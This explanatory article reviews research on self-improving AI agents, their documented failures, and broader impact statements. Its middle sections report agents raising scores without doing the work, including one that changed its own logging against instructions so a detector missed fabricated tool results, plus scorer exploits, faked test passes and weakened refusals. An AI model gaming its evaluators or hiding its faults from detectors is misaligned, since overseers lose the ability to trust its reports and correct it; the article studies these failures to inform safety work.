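# Potential harms of research on self-improving agents, and the norms for broader impact statements

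## What are self-improving agents and broader impact statements?

Self-improving agents are AI systems that change their own code, memory, skills or weights to get better at their tasks, and in some cases the task is improving themselves. A broader impact statement is a passage in a research paper that discusses the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. The largest machine learning conferences now expect authors to address these consequences in some form, including authors who submit papers on self-improving agents. Research on self-improvement is growing quickly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that their search found fewer than ten papers on the subject per quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

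### Models, agents and evaluators

An agent is a large language model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, which stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. On its own, the model retains nothing between calls. In an agent, the model receives a description of the current situation (a file, an error message, a web page), produces an action such as a command to run, receives the result, and repeats this until the job is done or it reaches a limit.

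The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. It divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which includes any safety constraints. An agent that can edit its whole scaffold can therefore edit those constraints too. The pair excludes intermediate plans and working notes from a single task because they disappear when the task ends. Under the paper's definition, an agent self-improves only when it uses signals from its own runs to make a lasting change to θ or Σ.

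A self-improving agent needs an evaluator to decide which of its changes to itself are improvements and should be kept. This benchmark, test or judge may be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a suite of software tests, a second language model that grades the work, or the agent's own self-assessment. Chen and colleagues rank these signals from formal proof checkers at the top to self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated gains follow this ranking. Training on self-generated data works for code and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, and degrades where no such check exists.

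### One improvement cycle

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) divides the self-improvement cycle into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating it and implementing it. Suppose an agent repairs software bugs and solves 40 of 100 practice tasks. It diagnoses the limitation by reading the logs of its failed attempts, and finds that it often changed a function without checking the other places that use it. It proposes a new tool that lists every use of a function, plus a line in the prompt about when to run it. To evaluate the revision, the modified agent attempts the 100 tasks again, and it solves 46. The program that runs the loop then implements the revision by saving the new version, and the next cycle starts from there. If the score had dropped to 38, the program would have discarded the change.

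The six extra tasks in this example may be luck. If each attempt succeeds partly by chance, a score near 40 out of 100 can vary from run to run with a standard deviation of up to about five points. A loop that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those with the best scores will keep some that were lucky and some that help only on those 100 tasks, along with real improvements. A careful study therefore tests the final agent on tasks that were not used to choose which changes to keep.

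Self-improving systems differ in how much people take part. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, the evaluator works automatically, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed fall into this second group. A closed loop, in which the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review, is rare in the published literature.

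### What an agent can change

In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, a company's position paper without experiments, Yang (2026) sorts self-improvement by the component that changes. The table below follows that order and adds an example for each component.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer or plan | Until the task ends | Self-Refine: a model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it |
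| Memory | Into later attempts | Reflexion: an agent stores written lessons from its failures |
| Skills | Into later tasks, as reusable procedures | Voyager: an agent builds up a library of working code routines |
| Prompts and control logic | Into every later task | Promptbreeder: a program breeds variants of a prompt and keeps the best |
| Weights | Until further training | STaR: a model trains on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer |
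| The improvement procedure | Into every later cycle | Gödel Agent: an agent rewrites the code that does the rewriting |

Yang also gives each level a typical risk, from low for answers to very high for the improvement procedure. These ratings are one author's judgment, and risk also depends on what the agent can access and how easily people can undo a change. A bad memory in an agent that holds a company's passwords could do more damage than a weight change inside a sealed test machine. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are quick and fairly easy to reverse, while weight changes take more resources and affect the model's behavior broadly.

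The levels also overlap. A skill can be a routine that acts on the world, such as gathering wood in a game, or one that patches the agent's own scaffold. An agent that stores a scaffold-patching routine and later improves it has begun to work on its own means of improvement.

### Where improvement becomes recursive

The notation in Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, makes the boundary easy to see. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its way of acting, r the score it receives and I the procedure that turns scores into a new policy. An ordinary self-improving agent follows

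πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ).

The policy changes at each step and the procedure I never does. In a recursive system the procedure has a time index of its own:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

where g is the overall goal. The output now includes the next version of the improver.

Authors disagree on how much the word "recursive" should cover. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any AI system that helps modify itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for later work and further improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it more broadly, to include any process in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, which speeds up research further, even if no single program edits itself. This broader process is well under way. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which the AI company Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's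 merged code as of May 2026. Most of the hope and worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI) concerns improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one, up to AI designing its own successor.

That sense requires more than an agent that can edit its own improvement procedure, because the edits may make the procedure worse or have no effect. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2015: self-modification, which need not improve anything (some computer viruses rewrite their own code); weak RSI, which improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns; and strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve. According to the same paper, no deployed system had convincingly reached strong RSI as of July 2026.

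The strong form can be tested by giving an early and a late version of the improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then comparing the agents they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, where they looked for it in 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as RSI. In 26 of the studies, the authors claimed a better improvement procedure. Twenty-three of those reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points at a matched budget. The other 22 systems may well have improved their improvers, but readers cannot tell from the papers. Because of this uncertainty, authors could either overstate or understate how much their work matters.

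### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

The idea of self-improving machines predates any system that could attempt self-improvement. The statistician Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the paper's most quoted passage, which Gizmodo also quotes, Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit that condition.

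Good gave no mechanism. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but it still depended on its user to evaluate the results by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical design that would not need that person. The machine starts with a program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a formal description of its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the code and tries to prove that they are worth making. When it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including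 the proof searcher. The utility of leaving the code alone takes into account any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes this test is the best available choice, given the machine's resources and starting assumptions.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine cannot adopt an improvement unless it can prove that the change is beneficial. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and limited time and memory put many more proofs out of reach. Current systems test changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own source code and selects among the resulting versions by their benchmark scores. Testing makes self-improvement practical, but it doesn't guarantee that a change is beneficial. If the test measures the wrong thing, or measures it badly, it will let harmful changes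 through, and the next cycle will build on them.

### What a broader impact statement is

A broader impact statement discusses how research could affect the world beyond the paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required one from every author in 2020 and later replaced the separate section with a checklist. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the 2020 instructions called for a statement of the work's potential impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences." The organizers wanted authors to consider useful applications as well as "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure," as quoted in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). A self-improving agent can cause harm in either of these last two ways, since someone can misuse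 an agent that works well, and an agent that works badly can do damage even when its user means well.

Several other texts and procedures resemble broader impact statements. One is the limitations section, which covers weaknesses in the support for a paper's claims, such as testing only one programming language or running the self-improvement loop once. A method could have no serious limitations and still have alarming consequences. The limitations section and the impact statement overlap when a technical weakness would hurt somebody once the method is in use, as when authors know that agents can fool their evaluator.

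A board at the researchers' institution grants research-ethics approval before a study starts, to protect the people who take part. An experiment in which an agent edits its own code and is tested on a public benchmark usually has no human participants, so it may never reach such a board. If a board does review a study, under the US federal regulation on human research it should exclude from its risk assessment the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which are the main subject of a broader impact statement.

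The conference carries out an ethics review. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) describes the process at NeurIPS in 2020, where ordinary reviewers could flag a paper and a team of ethics experts then looked at it. Unlike the impact statement, the review is done by people other than the paper's authors, and they may raise problems that the authors left out.

The US National Science Foundation judges grant proposals partly on their "broader impacts," which there mainly means benefits to society, such as education, wider participation in science or useful technology. A researcher who has written several of these proposals can easily, out of habit, write a broader impact statement for a conference paper that mentions no harms.

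### Three meanings of "harm of the research"

An agent can cause harm while researchers are running the experiment. If it has real tools, it could delete files, run up a large bill or reach computers outside the test environment. The researchers can limit such harm directly by restricting what the agent can access, and they can often tell from their logs whether anything went wrong.

Harm from use of a published method happens after publication and outside the original laboratory. Someone might download the code, connect it to a stronger model, replace the evaluator and give it a different goal. The original researchers no longer control any of this, although they did choose what to release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, so the absence of harm in the laboratory is only limited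 reassurance.

Harm from the field's overall direction would come from many papers together. If research on self-improvement as a whole makes AI more capable faster than people learn to supervise it, the damage could be very large, and withdrawing any one paper might change almost nothing. This kind of harm is the hardest to find evidence for. Sienicki and Sienicki treat organizational failure and competitive deployment as routes to catastrophe separate from misuse and from AI that pursues the wrong goals, and they insist that evidence for one step on a route does not establish the whole route. An agent that cheats on a test in one laboratory is good evidence about that experiment but much weaker evidence about the field's direction.

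Authors can address one of these harms correctly and leave out the others. For example, "All agents ran in an isolated container" is a good answer about the experiment, but it doesn't cover what happens once the code is public.

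## What has gone wrong in experiments with self-improving agents?

In experiments, self-improving agents have raised their scores without doing the work, lost part of their safety training and become worse at tasks they could already do. Nearly all of these failures happened in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and on narrow tasks such as repairing code, so the results are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would fail or how much harm it would cause.

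### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known failure comes from a system that mostly worked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the language model inside it stays the same. A run begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration then has four steps:

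1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance and having many children lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. In the main experiment it starts with 10, goes on to 50 more if it can still edit code, and faces a further 140 if it ranks among the best so far.

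The program archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, including agents that score below their parents. A weak agent can therefore become the ancestor of a strong one, and scores fell twice along the best agent's line of descent. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

Over 80 iterations, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from open-source software projects. In a separate run, its success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. One useful edit let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best answer.

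Most of this gain looks real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, and it kept its advantage when the researchers swapped in a different language model. Progress tapered off quickly in a control run where the original agent made all the edits. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents they generated.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

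In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix a fault in the agent itself. The language model sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool, with invented results, when its input grew very long. In one log, the fake record showed six software tests passing when the model had run none. The researchers wrote a detector for these fakes and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, with higher scores for fewer fakes and more consistent use of real tools.

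Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 with genuine countermeasures, such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not fixed the problem. It had changed its own logging, against an explicit instruction, so that the detector could no longer detect invented results. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

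The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code therefore reduces objective hacking but doesn't prevent it. It is also unclear whether the agent was trying to evade the detector. A clumsy attempt to tidy the logs could produce the same edit, and the loop would reward it just as much.

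### How often agents game their evaluators

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit the public run records of several systems. The model flagged at least one suspect edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. The figure was 73.6% for HyperAgents, which can also edit its own improvement procedure, and 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for better workflows.

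These percentages include any edit that breaks an integrity condition, such as the condition that a recorded score must match the real result. An edit counts whatever its cause and whether or not it helped the agent, so the percentages are not rates of cheating. When the researchers tested the auditor on planted examples, it missed about a quarter of the bad edits and flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. The real records have no verified labels, so the flagged edits are best treated as candidates for a person to check.

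*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a smaller set of runs in more detail. The Infinity Machine is a research agent for problems whose answers a program can check. Its designer ran it alone for six days on fourteen problems. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat their starting solution's score. In eight of those 39, a faulty scorer accounted for some or all of the gain.

Ganesan describes four incidents in which agents gamed their scorers. In one, the task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add two numbers. Within minutes, an agent reported a network with a single parameter, but it had moved the others to where the scorer did not count them. A stricter count gave five. In another, agents searched telescope data for planets passing in front of stars. The scorer did not limit credit for one-off dips in brightness, and an agent submitted 240 of them. In two of the four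 incidents, the agents' reports described the loophole before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so reading those reports is a safeguard that takes little effort.

In one run without human involvement, an agent wrote an evaluator that gave higher scores to larger solutions on a problem where smaller ones are better, and no automatic check caught the error. The system tested the evaluator on known cases, had a second agent attack it, and had a third agent recheck the final answer without seeing the evaluator. These checks could catch an evaluator that accepted invalid solutions, but none tested whether it ranked valid solutions in the right order. If the search had found a record-breaking solution, the system would have left it out of its report.

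All of these failures arose while agents searched for solutions, not from changes the system had made to itself. The Infinity Machine tested only one self-written change, a set of four notes drawn from earlier runs. The notes raised the score on practice tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so an automatic gate rejected them. The incidents are therefore evidence about how capable agents behave when their evaluators are weak, a situation that self-improvement loops also create.

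More optimization can make agents more likely to raise a score without improving performance on the real task. An early study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026) measured this in agents that repeatedly revised code to improve its score. These empty gains made up 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. The rate of empty gains rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as the number of steps grew from 10 to 100.

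Gaming can also become less frequent as agents modify themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed one line of self-modified agents on 38 test cases that had not been used to select them. The first agent gamed 21 cases (55%), a later one 15 (39%) and the last 12 (32%), while a version designed by people gamed 39%. The sample was small, and the researchers could not identify which edits caused the fall.

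### Why repeated selection favors rare exploits

A long run is risky even when each change is probably fine. Suppose each new variant independently has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Over 80 variants, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. The 1% is invented for illustration. At 0.1% the chance would be about 8%, and at 1% with 300 variants it would be about 95%.

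Selection then works in the exploit's favor. Ganesan's system picks parents with a rule modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which each candidate's weight is

σ(10(s − s̄)) / (1 + c).

Here s is the candidate's score, s̄ is the average of the three highest scores, c is the number of children the candidate already has, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one variant exploits a flaw and scores 1.0, every other variant scores 0.5, and none has children. The exploiting variant gets a weight of about 0.97 and each of the others about 0.16, so it is six times as likely as any other variant to become the next parent. Its advantage shrinks as it has more children, but those children can inherit the exploit. If the program returns the top scorer at the end, it returns the exploiting variant.

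Real variants share ancestors and a language model, so they are not independent, and the true chance could be higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that nobody inspects the winning variant. Zhang and colleagues inspected theirs and traced the misleading score to a particular edit.

### Loss of safety along four routes

Agents can also become less safe when nobody is attacking them and the evaluator works as intended. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behavior. They tested four ways this could happen, with the results below.

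| Route | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses from a small model that trained on tasks it had written itself | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt outside software containing hidden malicious code (best of six models) | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
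| Workflow | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Models that trained on data they had written themselves became less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In runs of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. A separate agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but not afterward.

The memory result is the most striking because the model's weights never changed. A coding agent worked through three rounds of software repair and wrote down the strategies it found. With those notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. The share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by more than that, because about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a success.

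Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was granting refunds too freely.

In one experiment, a program spent 20 iterations searching for the workflow, or arrangement of steps, that scored best on a coding benchmark. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one, and it had a danger that was not obvious from its steps. The combining step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious software tended to be the most dangerous.

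Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first could be unsafe in the second. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. This shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but the study had no comparison group of agents that wrote code without keeping it, so it doesn't show that self-improvement made them do so more often.

Most of the fixes were a sentence or two in the prompt, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. They recovered only part of the loss on the model, memory and workflow routes. More thorough fixes might do better. The researchers proposed some that they did not test, such as automatic security scans of new tools. All the refusal figures come from test prompts, so the harm in practice would depend on who uses the agent and what it can access.

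### Drift toward whatever pays

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked in *Alignment Tipping Process* whether experience can override alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. Their agents solved mathematics problems either by direct reasoning, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or with a more accurate coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore gave a higher expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on a simple problem (0.5 ÷ 1.2), or more than 10 percentage points on a hard one (0.5 ÷ 5).

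In each of five rounds, the agents worked through simple problems and then took a test of hard ones, with a record of their past choices and rewards in the prompt. One model had received extra training to use the tool appropriately, but its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without the extra training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single figure. The agents were misjudging when a tool was worth using, and a refusal to cause harm might hold up better.

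A second test gave eight agents a choice of whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. When success required four colluders, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%. The rate then rose as the agents saw that collusion was profitable. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion mostly died out.

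The word "collusion" makes this result sound worse than it is, because these payoffs include no victim and joining in was the profitable choice. Training also held up better in a third test, a bargaining game in which agents had to keep to assigned roles for six rounds. Experience can override training when it consistently rewards agents for departing from it, but this doesn't happen in every setting.

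### Forgetting earlier skills

Self-improvement can also damage ordinary competence. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, define capability erosion as a rise in error on earlier tasks after an update aimed at new ones. They also derive when to expect it. If the agent is already well adjusted to the old tasks, a small update raises its error on them by approximately

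(η²/2) gᵀHg,

where η is the size of the update, g is the direction that helps with the new task, and H describes how steeply error on the old tasks rises in each direction. An update does little damage if it changes parts of the agent that the old tasks don't depend on.

The clearest experiment used customer service agents for airlines, shops and telecom companies. The researchers began with a workflow suited to simple requests and let a language model rewrite it after failures on complex ones. Each rewrite tended to add another checking step, and the accumulated checks began to reject valid actions. The final agents solved 41.8% of the simple requests and 23.9% of the complex ones. When the researchers told the model to preserve the original workflow's core behavior, the agents solved 52.8% of the simple requests and 33.4% of the complex ones.

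The other routes showed smaller effects. A small model that trained itself on anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry ended up scoring 29.4% on anatomy questions, compared with 30.5% when its earlier skills were protected. That gap could be noise. Forgetting is also one of the easier failures to catch, because developers can rerun the old tests after every update, though they will miss it if they score only the newest tasks.

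### When improvement undermines later learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a self-modifying learner can make changes that improve its score on the available data but remove any guarantee that it can learn from new data.

The main example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labeling of d + 1 different points. With ten examples, a degree-nine polynomial can therefore score perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score would be no help in predicting the label of an eleventh point. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the existing examples, so a learner that evaluates itself by that fit can keep raising the degree, and each step looks harmless or helpful, until it has too little data to distinguish a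 real pattern from an accidental one.

The theorem uses VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. In the paper, a family is learnable if, for any source of data, enough examples will with high probability yield a predictor close to the best in the family. The researchers proved that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if everything it could turn itself into, taken together, has a finite VC dimension.

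Limiting each version of an agent separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but a learner that can move among all such families can reach every possible predictor.

The paper also offers a safeguard, the Two-Gate rule. The first gate accepts a change only if error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The second gate requires the new version to stay within a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance. Writing R for true error and R̂ for measured error, the first gate works because

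R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ.

Even if measurement error overstates the new version's performance and understates the old version's as much as possible, the true improvement is still at least τ. In a hypothetical case where ε is three percentage points and τ is one, measured error must fall by seven points. An agent that went from solving 40 of 100 practice tasks to solving 46 would not pass, and with only 100 tasks a realistic ε would be even larger. The rule fails if the agent can edit the gates.

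The theorem describes worst cases. It assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts, and nobody has a practical way to measure the capacity of a coding agent with open-ended tools. The proof that a learner will destroy its own guarantee also assumes that the learner values extra capacity. An agent without that preference might stop adding capacity well before it lost the guarantee, though the theorem does not ensure this.

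Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent can go on behaving well while it becomes harder to correct. They looked for a related effect in a small experiment with two simple classifiers, one trained up to a fixed limit and the other trained past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training error was nearly twice as large in the second classifier, at 0.058 compared with 0.030. After both received the same corrective training, accuracy improved by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second, with a reported spread of more than 0.3 points around each figure. The difference of 0.06 points is too small to establish that the second classifier was harder to correct.

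## What harm could this research do to society?

The failures in the experiments above stayed almost entirely inside test environments. To harm society, this research would have to make AI much more capable, or spread capable AI faster than people can deal with it. Much of the worry is about the broader kind of recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over more and more of the research and development (R&D) behind the next AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if this loop is strong enough, advances that would have taken years could arrive within months.

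### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best-known figures come from *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. Besides Claude's 80% share of merged code, they report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They call this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower.

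Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, calculated that an eightfold increase in code means researchers are more than twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

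Claude has improved most clearly on tasks where someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks the new model to make that code run faster. The best result averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so the April result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster.

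Claude-based agents have also worked on the open AI safety question of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong,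 it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows improvement between models, but it can't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

Newer figures show the same trend. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the share of its R&D work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

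METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study, based on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own index of test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

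Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated twofold speedup depends heavily on method. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Some speedup is well supported, but the figure of two is a best guess and applies to tasks with clear answers.

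### What could stop the loop from accelerating

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before, which limits the overall speedup. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If agents did half of a project's work 12 times as fast, the project would still take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its original time, making it about 1.8 times as fast overall. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human review becoming the bottleneck once its engineers began to merge more code.

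Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues compare this effect with the growth of the AI workforce after full automation, using a number that equals 1 when the two cancel out. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At these values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

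Those estimates rest on limited data, and limits on computing power and time may well hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the amount they need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. The evidence on whether it grows that way is mixed. A single training run can also take three months or more.

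Favaro and Clark concede that the steep curves in their essay may eventually flatten, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI attributed the change to reasoning models, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

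Published gains in self-improving agents can also be fragile. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. Earlier studies mostly reported a single run with the tasks in a fixed order. When Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times, the notes made results less consistent in 17 of 24 comparisons, and the best and worst runs of the same experiment differed by up to 10 percentage points.

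On WebArena, a set of 812 browsing tasks, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The usual order put easier tasks first, and when the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. One partial explanation is that agents that could use only a browser kept writing notes advising themselves to call programming interfaces they couldn't reach. Better information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss. These results are a good reason not to trust a gain that someone has measured only once, but they are weak evidence about companies that retrain their models, because the agents in the main experiments used a small model whose weights never changed.

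Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because AI never acquires good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short, and society gradually absorbs the systems it already has. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends largely on the supply of computing power. They consider a stall unlikely and think current evidence points to the second future. Clark went further in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), putting the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

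Anthropic has a commercial interest in such forecasts. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when the essay appeared. But METR's study supports the claim that AI is speeding up the work, though it doesn't establish the third future. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating research assistance as evidence of a sustained, largely autonomous process.

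### Expected benefits

Supporters of this research expect large benefits from it. Favaro and Clark write that AI that can build itself could bring "enormous good for the world in science, healthcare, and beyond." Chan and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on the dangers, think it could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that has opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, presents it as a way to achieve more with less computing power, which would give Japan a chance to compete at the frontier. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) also give a technical motive in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, arguing that expert-written training data is expensive and that human feedback becomes less informative as models approach their teachers' level.

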